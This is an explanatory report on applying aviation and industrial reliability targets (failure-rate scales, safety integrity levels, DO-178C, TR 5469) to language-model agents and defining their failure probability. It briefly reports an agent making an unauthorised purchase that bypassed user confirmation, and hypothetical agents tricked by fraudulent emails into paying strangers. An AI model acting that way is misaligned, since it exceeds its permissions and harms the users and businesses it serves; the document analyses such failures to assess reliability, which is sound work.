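# Applying the reliability targets of safety-critical engineering to language-model agents

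## What do reliability targets in safety-critical engineering require, and of what?

Safety-critical engineering is the design of systems whose failure can kill or injure people, such as aircraft controls, railway signals and the shutdown systems of chemical plants. Engineers in these fields work to reliability targets, which are numerical limits on how often a particular dangerous failure may happen. The best-known target, from civil aviation, limits the probability of a failure that would bring down an airliner to about one in a billion per flight hour.

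A language-model agent is a language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, running in a loop with software tools so that it chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. As people give these agents more consequential work, it is natural to ask whether anyone can write an aviation-style reliability target for one, build an agent that meets it, and demonstrate that it does. The answer depends largely on what the existing targets mean, which is narrower than readers might assume from the headline figures.

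### Failure rates, demands and exposure

Safety targets concern dangerous failures, meaning those that can lead to the harm a system is there to prevent. A household smoke alarm fails dangerously if it stays silent during a fire, whereas going off at burnt toast is only a nuisance. A failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure, for example about one silent breakdown per ten years of service. The householder cares more about the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the alarm is not working on the day of a fire. A demand is any event that requires the system to provide protection.

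Testing connects the two quantities. If the householder presses the test button once a year, a broken alarm stays broken for half a year on average, so the alarm is not working about 5 per cent of the time (0.1 failures a year × 0.5 years). Testing the same alarm monthly reduces this to about 0.4 per cent. In a home where a fire starts once in fifty years, the alarm would miss about one fire every 1,000 years with yearly testing and one every 12,000 years with monthly testing.

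The remaining factor is severity. Safety engineers use a scale that allows faults causing discomfort to be fairly common but requires faults that kill many people to be very rare.

### The aviation scale

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives its version of the scale in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for manufacturers of large passenger aircraft. The scale applies to "failure conditions", which are effects on the aircraft or the people in it, whatever combination of faults causes them.

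| Severity | Typical effect | Upper limit, average probability per flight hour | Verbal equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | Probable |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | Remote |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | 10⁻⁷ | Extremely remote |
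| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | Extremely improbable |

All the limits are order-of-magnitude figures, and in the two strictest classes the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for thirty years, accumulates 90 million hours. Over that time, a catastrophic failure condition exactly at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour has roughly a 9 per cent chance of occurring. This fits the FAA's verbal definition of an "extremely improbable" condition as one that nobody expects to see in the whole operational life of all aircraft of the type.

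Whether a failure probability is stated per hour or per flight can affect how safe a system looks. A fault that matters only during landing would seem ten times rarer if the manufacturer averaged its probability over a ten-hour flight. The FAA does not allow this, and applies the limit to each flight as a whole when the danger is confined to one phase.

The one-in-a-billion limit was somewhat improvised, as an FAA appendix shows. In the 1960s the British aviation authority, then certifying Concorde, put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. It reasoned that Concorde's systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Proving that all catastrophic failure conditions together stayed below this rate was impractical, so the authority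 assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred of them and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. The European regulator plans to apply the same limit to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness.

So 10⁻⁹ is one failure condition's share of a total allowance, and the tenth and the hundred used to calculate it were both estimates. An aircraft with a thousand catastrophic failure conditions, each just inside its limit, would reach the original one-in-a-million accident rate from those conditions alone. The FAA says that the values are not accident-rate goals and that it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

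A calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ is not enough to win approval. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is, and regulators give little weight to the calculation if experience shows that the failure condition can occur. Engineers reach 10⁻⁹ by designing systems in which a catastrophe requires more than one failure, then multiplying the probabilities of those failures. In one example, FAA guidance pairs a part that fails twice in 100,000 hours with a second part that fails once in a million hours and whose failure can stay hidden for ten hours. On a flight of two and a half hours, the two probabilities are 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁵, and their product is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The product is within the limit, but the design still does not comply, because once the hidden failure has happened, a failure of the first part alone would cause a catastrophe,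 and that part fails too often. The multiplication also assumes that the two parts fail independently, and the manufacturer has to establish this separately.

### Safety integrity levels

Outside aviation, the most widely used scale comes from IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions. The scale has four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 is the strictest. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) reproduces the bands from IEC 61511, the matching standard for the process industries.

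| Level | Average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Average frequency of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Which column applies depends on how often the function has to act. The per-demand column is for functions in low-demand mode, which act only on demand, with demands no more than once a year, according to *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) by the testing company Intertek. The per-hour column in IEC 61508 covers both high-demand mode, in which a function acts on demand more than once a year, and continuous mode, in which it keeps equipment safe as part of normal operation. Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?* gives the burner control of a furnace and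 the fly-by-wire control of an aircraft as examples of continuous operation. The limits in the two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, and a year has 8,760 hours, so at one demand a year the limits are about equal.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of the standard, allows no target below the lower limit of SIL 4 for a function that a single safety-related system carries out. That limit is 10⁻⁵ per demand or 10⁻⁹ per hour, which the draft describes as what relatively complex systems, such as programmable electronics, can currently achieve. Simpler devices may do better. The second edition, from 2010, is still current, and in *Standards Development*, The 61508 Association expects the third in early 2027.

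Engineers start from the harm and derive the required safety integrity level from it. For a low-demand function, the permitted probability of failure on demand is the tolerable rate of the hazardous event divided by the rate of demands. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is* reproduces this calculation from the IEC's explanatory material.

Lundteigen and colleagues work through a case from a gas plant. A drum collects gas from equipment that has to lose pressure quickly, and when the pressure in the drum gets too high, an outlet must open so that the gas can flow to a flare and burn. The hazardous event is the outlet staying shut, which is tolerable once in 10,000 years. The electronic safety function consists of a sensor, a small computer (the "logic solver") and a valve. Its backup is a mechanical device that opens by itself at a slightly higher pressure,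 and the figures imply that this device fails once in a hundred demands. The electronic function may therefore fail when needed once in a hundred years. At two demands a year, its probability of failure on demand must not exceed 0.005, which is SIL 2. At twenty demands a year, with the same equipment and the same potential harm, the limit drops to 0.0005, which is SIL 3.

The same allowance of one failure in a hundred years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, which falls in SIL 1 regardless of how often demands arrive. IEC 61511 permits either measure for high-demand functions but, as the three engineers complain, gives no guidance on choosing between them. A claim of "SIL 2" is hard to interpret without the demand rate and the measure used.

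The components must share this allowance. In the example, the sensor fails dangerously once in a million hours, the valve three times and the logic solver 0.1 times. To hold the whole chain at 0.005, the operator must test it every 2,439 hours, or between three and four times a year. With twenty demands a year, the chain would need 36 tests a year, and testing that often wears out the equipment. The valve accounts for nearly three quarters of the allowance and the logic solver, the only part that computes anything, for about 2 per cent. An agent that replaced the logic solver and had to stay within the same share could fail on no more than about one demand in 8,000. This comparison is only approximate, because the logic solver's rate describes hardware failures, and the standards deal with software faults by other means.

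### What the number attaches to

In each of these cases the target applies to a named failure of a named function under stated conditions. An aircraft as a whole therefore has no 10⁻⁹ rating and, strictly, a computer as a whole has no SIL 3 rating. An airliner's flight controls can meet the catastrophic limit even if its entertainment system crashes every week.

Failures can be easy to name even when the technology is complicated. The FAA gives the example of a system that warns pilots of windshear, a sudden change in the wind. It can fail in only three ways that matter to the aircraft: it raises a false alert, gives misleading information or stops predicting. Engineers can assign each failure a severity and a limit on its probability. They must define the operating conditions just as carefully. A manufacturer whose aircraft is meant to land in fog must normally assume fog with a probability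 of 1, and may not lower the estimated risk by counting clear days.

Even aviation does not apply this method to everything. The FAA exempts certain cabin safety equipment for evacuations from the probability requirements, because evacuations unfold in so many ways that it could not define scenarios for the calculation. It requires particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations instead. It also does not consider it feasible at present to quantify flight crew errors. In both cases, the FAA kept the safety requirement but dropped the probability because circumstances and responses vary too much. They also vary widely for an agent with open-ended instructions.

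### Language-model agents and their runs

A language model is a large neural network that takes in a text and computes the probability that each possible token (a word or a piece of one) comes next. A surrounding program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. To make an agent, developers let the model write commands as well as prose. The program executes each command, such as a database search, and adds the result to the text. The model then continues until it produces a final answer.

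A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so two attempts at the same job can differ from the first sentence. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours likelier tokens. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so in theory the same input should always give the same output. In practice it often does not. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can alter the order in which its chips add up the long sums inside the network. The difference is tiny and usually harmless, but when two tokens are nearly tied it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model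 writes afterwards builds on that token. In an agent, the changed token may be part of a command, which then returns a different result. Web pages, files and clocks also change between attempts.

Engineers can remove the numerical part of this variation by fixing the order of operations, though this usually slows computation somewhat. Fixing the order makes failures easier to reproduce but does not make them rare, because an agent that responds identically to identical wording can still fail when a customer rephrases the request.

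Suppose a shop asks an agent to refund a customer for a duplicate order. Each action the agent takes, such as looking up the account or issuing the refund, is a step. The whole job is a task, and each attempt at it is a run. If developers try the agent ten times on each of 100 such tasks and 930 of the 1,000 runs succeed, its pass rate is 93 per cent. A run in which the agent gives up and asks for help counts the same in the pass rate as one in which it pays a stranger, but a safety engineer would count these failures separately. A target in the style of the aviation scale would specify the function (refunds), the dangerous failure (money to the wrong account), the conditions (these kinds of request, this database) and the unit of exposure.

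The unit matters a great deal at the volumes agents can handle. If an agent issued 1,000 valve commands a day at a chemical plant, and any wrong command could release gas, the per-hour column would apply. Its loosest limit, 10⁻⁵ per hour, would allow about one wrong command in four million. An agent that got 99.9 per cent of its commands right would issue one wrong command a day on average.

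## How do the standards treat software, which does not wear out?

The valve in the gas-plant example has a failure rate because valves corrode, stick and wear. A program does none of these things, so after ten years a copy runs exactly as it did on the first day, and any mistake in it was there from the start. The standards therefore separate failures caused by worn parts from failures caused by faulty designs, and engineers applying them normally calculate probabilities only for the first kind.

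### Random and systematic failures

A random hardware failure occurs at an unpredictable time because a physical part has degraded. Engineers can estimate the rate of such failures by counting them across many identical parts, and can fix each one by replacing the part. A systematic failure comes from a fault in the design or specification and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. An identical replacement would have the same fault, so the only remedy is to change the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures.

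In 2015 the FAA ordered airlines to switch off the electrical power of their Boeing 787s at regular intervals. The software in the aircraft's generator control units contained a counter that overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, which made the unit shut down its generator. (It takes about 248 days to count 2³¹ hundredths of a second, the limit of a common type of 32-bit number.) The 787 has four of these main units so that it can keep operating if one fails, but four units that started up together would also have shut down together, possibly in flight. If the hardware of each unit failed once in 100,000 hours, the chance of all four failing independently in the same hour would be 10⁻²⁰, but this calculation does not apply to the counter overflow because those failures would not be independent.

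A software failure can still have a probability, because the situations that trigger it occur unpredictably. If one landing approach in a million produces the combination of sensor readings that exposes a fault, the software fails on one approach in a million. This rate depends on the approaches as much as on the program, so an airline that starts flying to different airports can change it without any change to the code.

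The failures of a language-model agent are mostly systematic too. Suppose the refund agent tends to pay the wrong person when two customers share a name. Its weights, the numbers set by training, do not degrade, so the tendency remains until someone changes the model, its instructions or the software around it. Because the model picks tokens with some randomness, the error may appear in only three attempts out of a hundred. This makes it look like a random hardware fault, but a second copy of the agent would have the same weakness.

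### From severity to software level in aviation

In aviation, the severity of a failure condition determines both a limit on its probability and a design assurance level, which sets how rigorously developers must work. The levels run from A, for catastrophic conditions, to E, for those with no effect on safety. The standard DO-178C, which the US body RTCA published in 2011, gives the details for software.

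| Level | Most severe failure condition | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | What tests must exercise in the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

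Most of the objectives concern a chain of documents. Developers write down what the software must do, refine this into requirements detailed enough to code from, and then write the code. At the stricter levels, they also record which requirement each piece of code implements. These links must work in both directions, so that a reviewer can find unimplemented requirements or code that no requirement calls for. Testers derive their tests from the requirements, and at levels A to C they measure how much of the code those tests exercised, which is called structural coverage.

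Suppose the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, may deploy only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, but a programmer types "or" instead of "and". A test with both conditions true and another with both false will produce both outcomes, and the faulty code passes both tests. Level A also requires tests in which each condition alone changes the outcome. One of these, in which the pilot pulls the lever while the aircraft is in the air, exposes the mistake because the faulty code deploys the reversers.

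Meeting all 71 objectives does not give software a failure rate. DO-178C explicitly warns against inferring a failure rate from the software level and using it in the safety assessment like a hardware failure rate. The reason, given in FAA guidance from 1988, is that it is not feasible to assess the number or kinds of errors that remain in software after development and testing. When a manufacturer calculates that the probability of a failure condition is below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the calculation covers hardware, and the manufacturer justifies the software by showing that it was developed in the prescribed way.

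### Industrial plants and cars

IEC 61508 makes the same division. Engineers calculate the probability of random hardware failures and compare it with the band for the safety integrity level (SIL). For systematic failures, the standard uses systematic capability, a scale from 1 to 4 for how much confidence the development process justifies. According to the standard, integrity against systematic failures usually cannot be quantified. A SIL 3 function normally needs software with a systematic capability of 3.

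Developers reach a given capability largely by choosing techniques from the standard's tables, which grade each technique for each level. Tests that execute every statement are "recommended" at SIL 1 and "highly recommended" from SIL 2. Tests of every branch become highly recommended at SIL 3, and tests of the individual conditions joined by "and" or "or" only at SIL 4. A developer who omits a highly recommended technique has to justify the omission. From SIL 2 upwards, the current tables, from 2010, also advise against using AI to correct faults.

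There are two partial exceptions. The tables include probabilistic testing, which does estimate a failure probability, and existing software may qualify through a documented record of use. Both depend on the amount of observed failure-free operation, which a later section covers.

ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, rates each hazard by its severity, how often drivers meet the situation and how well they could control it. Its numerical targets also cover random hardware failures, and it prescribes development methods for software instead. But a car can cause harm even when nothing in it has failed. An emergency braking system might mistake a cyclist painted on the back of a van for a real one and brake hard on a motorway, even though every component works and the code matches its specification. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of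 the intended functionality". It requires developers to search for the conditions that trigger them, improve or restrict the function, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Many dangerous failures of language-model agents would fall under ISO 21448. If a fraudster writes a convincing email and the agent pays him, no part has broken and the surrounding program has executed the agent's command correctly.

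### Does careful development show that failures are rare?

Safety engineers have long disputed whether any of this process supports a claim about failure rates. Those who think it does point out that faults enter software by familiar routes, such as ambiguous requirements or untested branches, and that the objectives block these routes. They can also cite the safety record of airliners, which have relied on software to fly since the late 1980s. Investigators have attributed hardly any deaths to errors in the code itself. Testing alone could not have established this reliability in advance, so regulators would have had little besides the process to rely on.

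The sceptics reply that nobody has measured how much a given level improves reliability. The limit on probability for a catastrophic condition is a hundred times stricter than for a hazardous one, yet Level A adds only two objectives and twelve independent checks to Level B. There is no evidence that these additions make software a hundred times more reliable. The good record may be due as much to experienced teams, cautious designs and pilots who cope when automation goes wrong. Careful coding also does not correct a bad requirement. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, flight-control software was doing what its designers had specified when it repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from a single sensor.

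The sceptics seem right about the numbers. The record is decent evidence that rigorous development reduces faults, but not of how much it reduces them.

The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and John Rushby have proposed a way to include process evidence in a probability calculation. They treat careful development as grounds for believing that the software contains no relevant fault. The chance of failure is then the chance that a fault exists, multiplied by the chance of failure if one does. Suppose an assessor is 99.9 per cent confident that no dangerous fault remains, and assumes that any remaining fault would cause a failure once in 10,000 hours. The estimated failure rate is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. This approach offers almost nothing for a language-model agent, because nobody can seriously claim that a current model has no dangerous faults. The chance that a fault exists is therefore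 close to 1, and the estimate depends entirely on measured failures.

Dong, Huang and colleagues accept this consequence in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They argue that the apparent randomness of machine-learning components calls for probabilistic claims, and they derive a limit on the probability that a component misclassifies a random input from the system's safety target. They suggest setting this limit so that the system is at least as safe as a conventional system or a human doing the same job. Their method is for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, and an agent's possible outputs are far less orderly.

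Aviation's standards writers have not fully settled this question for machine learning. One slide in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of a joint draft by the American standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The same slide equates safety in machine learning with performance at thresholds and the acceptance of errors. A model that engineers accept with a known error rate is "correct" only in the sense that it makes no more errors than they agreed to.

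### Which process objectives can a trained model meet?

The most detailed comparison is in ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI and functional safety, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces in full. An annex reviews whether each software technique in IEC 61508 applies to AI.

Many of the software techniques in the standards work for language-model agents. Developers can keep versions of a trained model under control, test it as a black box, repeat the tests after every change and analyse the effects of failures. The code libraries that run the model and the program that executes an agent's commands are conventional software, so developers can review them in the usual way. The other techniques are harder to apply to the model's weights.

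Traceability fails because no requirement corresponds to a particular weight. In a trained model, the choice of training data largely replaces the written specification. TR 5469 gives the example of a system that must detect all pedestrians on a road, whose developers would struggle to define every case, such as a person in a wheelchair. A shop can write "never pay anyone except the customer who placed the order" into its agent's instructions, but this only adds text for the model to process, and a reviewer cannot find the part of the model that enforces the rule.

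Developers cannot isolate a language model's safety measures from one another. In conventional software, each identified risk usually has its own countermeasure, which testers can check separately. TR 5469 warns that if developers add training examples to stop a model from paying strangers, the new data may also change how it handles other risks. They would therefore have to test everything again.

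Structural coverage is easy to achieve for a language model but means little. A typical model performs nearly the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every token, so one short test runs almost all of its code and uses most of its weights. Some models send each token through only part of the network and need more tests to reach the rest. Full coverage of the thrust-reverser program meant that testers had examined each decision the programmer wrote, but a model's decision to pay a customer or a stranger depends on billions of weights in combination, so testers have no list of decisions to examine. According to the annex, formal proof, which IEC 61508 also recommends at its stricter levels, is hardly possible for a whole AI application.

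TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing standards are sufficient for Class I, while Class II also requires additional methods. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces risk sufficiently. Simple models with parameters that engineers can inspect may be Class I, while deep-learning models are more likely to be Class II or III. TR 5469 does not classify language-model agents, but one with open-ended instructions would most likely be Class III today.

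### Byrnes's argument about understanding

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who spent five years as a physicist at an engineering firm, thinks the gap is more than a lack of techniques. Some of his former colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument that had to work in the sun's outer atmosphere. They knew exactly what each subsystem had to do, such as deliver a measurement at fixed intervals within stated limits of noise and drift. They also understood the mechanism well enough to predict test results in numbers, so any discrepancy meant they had missed something. That understanding let them trust the equipment in conditions they could not fully reproduce on the ground.

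Byrnes contrasts this with a future AI that founds and runs an innovative company. Nobody could write down what it should do on a given day, and part of its value would come from doing things nobody had thought of. He still thinks such an AI would badly need high-reliability engineering, because some mistakes would be irreversible, but he says he does not know how to provide it.

One commenter replied that engineers could aim for very high reliability on much narrower tasks, even if this left the larger problem unsolved. Byrnes answered that a car can be 99.99 per cent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and useless in cold rain. Another commenter proposed specifying only the outcomes that must not happen and the states in which they become possible, as some accident-prevention methods do. Byrnes had anticipated a version of this, arguing that nobody knows how to build a prohibition such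 as "don't break the law" into an AI with the required understanding either. A third suggestion was to apply reliability engineering to simple things around the AI, such as a switch that cuts power to its data centre.

The replies about narrow tasks and forbidden outcomes are stronger when applied to the agents of 2026 than to the AI Byrnes had in mind. A shop, for example, can specify quite precisely which refunds are wrong. His point about understanding still applies, because engineers can write a precise rule without knowing why the model follows it in tests or whether it will follow it when a customer writes something unusual. The power switch avoids this difficulty because engineers understand switches, but somebody still has to know when to use it.

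### Standards for machine learning in late 2026

Standards bodies have been working on the gap for several years, and most of the results are still drafts. TR 5469 contains guidance but no requirements. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's page on the project, the first part of its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will set requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and for AI that helps to develop safety functions. BSI, DIN's British counterpart, describes the series as covering all types of AI unless otherwise stated, which would include generative models. The third part, a collection of examples, was still a committee draft when comments closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. Carmakers already have a published specification, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024),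 which covers safety requirements, data quality and the evidence needed for a safety argument.

In aviation, the joint draft that SAE International and EUROCAE presented in 2025 is much narrower. It covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to Level C, so it excludes models whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. It also excludes typical language models, because developers usually refine them by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and receives scores. The two bodies had aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's working-group page, *WG-114*, lists a target of 31 December 2026. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

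In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed general rules for trustworthy AI, covering systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not published its responses as of September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal would adapt the rules to particular areas of aviation. Separately, EASA (2026) published a draft concept paper in June that extends its technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present. The agency's guidance also counts large language models as AI, but this falls far short of approving one for a safety function.

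The standards are strictest about models that keep learning in service. TR 5469 accepts them only where the AI is not part of the safety function and cannot affect it. Most deployed language models would formally avoid this restriction, since their weights stay fixed between releases. But an agent that saves notes in one run and reads them in the next can behave differently after a month of work, even though its weights haven't changed. A rule written for retraining might not cover this.

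Language-model agents can enter safety-critical engineering more easily as development tools. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. An agent could then draft flight-control code if people and qualified tools check the code against its requirements, as they would check a human programmer's. These checks would have to catch the agent's mistakes, but the agent's output would be ordinary code, which reviewers can trace line by line.

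## Can a failure probability be defined for an open-ended agent?

Careful development cannot establish how often an agent fails, so a reliability figure for one has to come from observed failures. Before counting them, engineers must settle what the figure is a probability of. For software that acts on demand they have a standard answer, which Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes as a sum:

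probability of failure on demand = Σ P(x) × O(x)

The sum covers every possible demand x. P(x) is the probability that the next demand is x, and these probabilities together form the system's operational profile. O(x) is 1 if the software fails dangerously on x and 0 otherwise. The oracle is the procedure for determining which value applies.

An agent may fail on only some runs of the same demand, so O(x) becomes a probability. Suppose 2 per cent of refund requests involve two customers who share a name, and the agent pays the wrong one in 3 per cent of those cases. Another 1 per cent involve an expired card, and the agent pays the wrong account in 0.5 per cent of those. It makes no wrong payments on other requests. The probability of a wrong payment is then 0.02 × 0.03 + 0.01 × 0.005 = 0.00065, or about one request in 1,500.

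An agent's randomness therefore does not rule out defining a failure probability. It is harder to say whether anyone can specify what the definition requires for an open-ended agent: what counts as a failure, the oracle, the unit of exposure, the operational profile and the operating conditions.

### Failures and how to recognise them

In conventional software, a failure is a departure from the specification. A request such as "sort out my travel" has no specification, so the assessor has to decide what counts as a failure. That decision also determines whether the resulting figure measures reliability or safety. Reliability is the probability of delivering the required service without failure under stated conditions, while safety is freedom from intolerable harm. A refund agent that gives up on half its requests is unreliable but may still be safe. One that completes 99.9 per cent of them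 correctly and sends the remaining refunds to strangers is reliable by most standards but unsafe. The formula works for both properties, but a safety figure should count only dangerous failures.

Security is harder to fit into the formula. If one wording in a million would trick the agent into paying a stranger, ordinary customers will almost never use it, but a fraudster who discovers it will use it repeatedly. The operational profile then depends on the agent's weaknesses. For this reason, Xingyu Zhao leaves attackers out of reliability claims and wants a separate argument about them.

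An agent can also do harm while pursuing its goal. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which OpenAI's Operator agent made an unauthorised purchase, bypassing the user's confirmation. A check based only on whether the order was completed would have passed that run.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026), a proposed evaluation for agents, shows what an oracle for an agent can look like. Each task has a description in ordinary language, an initial state of the environment, a set of available tools, and a verifier that compares the final state with the initial one and returns success or failure. For a refund, the verifier could compare the shop's ledger before and after the run and confirm, without human judgment, that exactly one payment of the right amount went to the customer who placed the order. This check covers only what the ledger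 records. To detect that the agent also emailed the customer's address to somebody else, the shop would need a second check on the log of the agent's actions.

Where no such check is possible, people or other models must judge the results, and their mistakes limit what testing can show. They must also agree on how to treat an agent that declines a task. Xingyu Zhao cites experiments by Zhou and colleagues, who sorted answers from several families of language models into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Models trained to follow instructions were correct more often, but they also avoided fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers, some of which human judges missed. A single score for correctness would not show this change.

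### Units, frequencies and conditions

Engineers could count an agent's failures per token, per step, per task or per hour of operation. A task is closer than a step to what safety engineers mean by a demand, because it comes from outside the agent and has a beginning. The agent largely creates the input to its own next step. For example, if it searches the database for the wrong name, it reads the wrong record next.

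The assessor has to define where the task ends. In Xingyu Zhao's example, a conversation about a disputed bill can end with an answer, a transfer to a human, a customer who gives up, or a limit on the number of turns. The assessor must also decide in advance which of these endings count as failures and what the system may remember from one conversation to the next.

The operational profile matters because faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products found that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of these faults would prevent one failure in fifty years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. The shop can estimate an agent's profile from its records of past requests, but those records will contain few examples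 of the rarest requests, some of which may be the most dangerous.

Finally, a failure probability holds only under stated operating conditions. For an agent, these include the model version, its instructions, its permissions, and the databases and websites it can reach. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) says that every safety case (the documented argument that a system is safe enough) should describe the domain in which the system is expected to operate. A shop controls most of these conditions for its refund agent, but when an agent can browse the web, strangers control many of them and can change them at any time.

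### The argument that the formula does not transfer

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University argue that engineers cannot yet apply the classical definition of reliability to agents. The definition requires a well-defined failure, a known operational profile and a bounded set of operating conditions, and they consider all three ill-defined for agents. Failure is ambiguous because an agent can reach a correct outcome by an unsafe route, or produce a result that looks acceptable but violates an implicit constraint. The operational profile is open-ended because the agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed at design time. The operating conditions change with the surrounding software, data and users. Applying the definition anyway would mean assuming a fixed distribution of tasks, a fixed environment and a single notion of failure.

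They propose instead starting with what people can already measure, such as whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, and developing the formal definitions in parallel. They point out that software reliability engineering also began with counting defects, well before it had mature models. They eventually want failure definitions and exposure models for agents too, so they disagree with the classical approach mostly about timing.

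Of the three objections, the one about the operational profile is much the hardest to answer. If an agent will accept any instruction and open any page, nobody can list the demands it will face and attach frequencies to them, and without frequencies the formula cannot be evaluated. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) describe a related difficulty for safety engineers in *What's Your Context*: the complexity of general-purpose AI can exceed the context-specific bounds of established assurance methods. The other two objections are easier to answer. Failure is ambiguous in any system until somebody defines it, and an assessor can add forbidden actions and unsafe routes to the definition, as in the Operator case. Drifting conditions are a real problem, but engineers can freeze some of them and reassess when others change.

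### Xingyu Zhao's case for keeping the concepts

Xingyu Zhao, who works on software reliability at Wuhan University and the University of Warwick, starts from the opposite position. He argues that a language model is still software, so the same concepts apply and only the modelling gets harder. He avoids the open-ended profile by assessing a model's reliability for particular users rather than in general. Since a program's failure rate depends on the inputs it receives, a reliability claim has to specify those users and be based on their profile.

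He then compares how difficult ten modelling decisions are for a coin toss, safety software, an image classifier, an autonomous vehicle and a language-model service. The table shows the two extremes, the coin toss and the language-model service, with his billing assistant as the example of the service.

| Decision | Coin toss | Billing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| **What to measure** | | |
| Claim | Probability of heads | Probability of a severe failure |
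| Unit | One toss | One conversation, with a defined end |
| Failure | Tails | Several kinds, of different severity |
| Oracle | Look at the coin | Rules or a model as judge, checked by experts |
| **How use and behaviour vary** | | |
| Random process | Same chance on every toss | Random choice of tokens, plus the state of the conversation |
| Dependence | None | Conversations may share a customer, an incident or a retrieved document |
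| Operational profile | None needed | Mix of disputes, languages and customers |
| Variation within one demand | None | Wording, formatting, layout of attachments |
| **How far to trust the result** | | |
| Uncertainty | Standard formula for a proportion | Errors from all the decisions above |
| Lifetime of the claim | While the coin stays the same | Until the service, its users or the judging rules change |

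Each of these problems also occurs in other systems. Autonomous vehicles share most of them. For example, adjacent miles are not independent trials, because they have the same weather and traffic. A language-model service is hard to assess because it has all of these problems at once.

The eighth decision, variation within one demand, is the least familiar. An operational profile has to group inputs, since no shop can list every sentence a customer might write. Grouping does no harm for a calculator that ignores spaces, because "17+25" and "17 + 25" give the same answer, but a language-model agent may respond differently to two wordings of the same refund request. Xingyu Zhao cites tests by Sclar and colleagues in which changing the prompt's format, but not its meaning, shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a small model from 2023, by up to 76 percentage points. He notes that this does not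 show how often the bad formats would occur in practice.

He therefore adds a second layer of frequencies for how a given group of users phrases each demand. Suppose nine customers in ten use a plain wording on which the agent fails once in 1,000 times, and the tenth writes a rambling message on which it fails once in 20. The probability of failure is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0059. An assessor who tested only the plain wording would report 0.001, about a sixth of the true figure. If the test messages are a fair sample of what customers write, they already include this variation, and adjusting for it again would count it twice.

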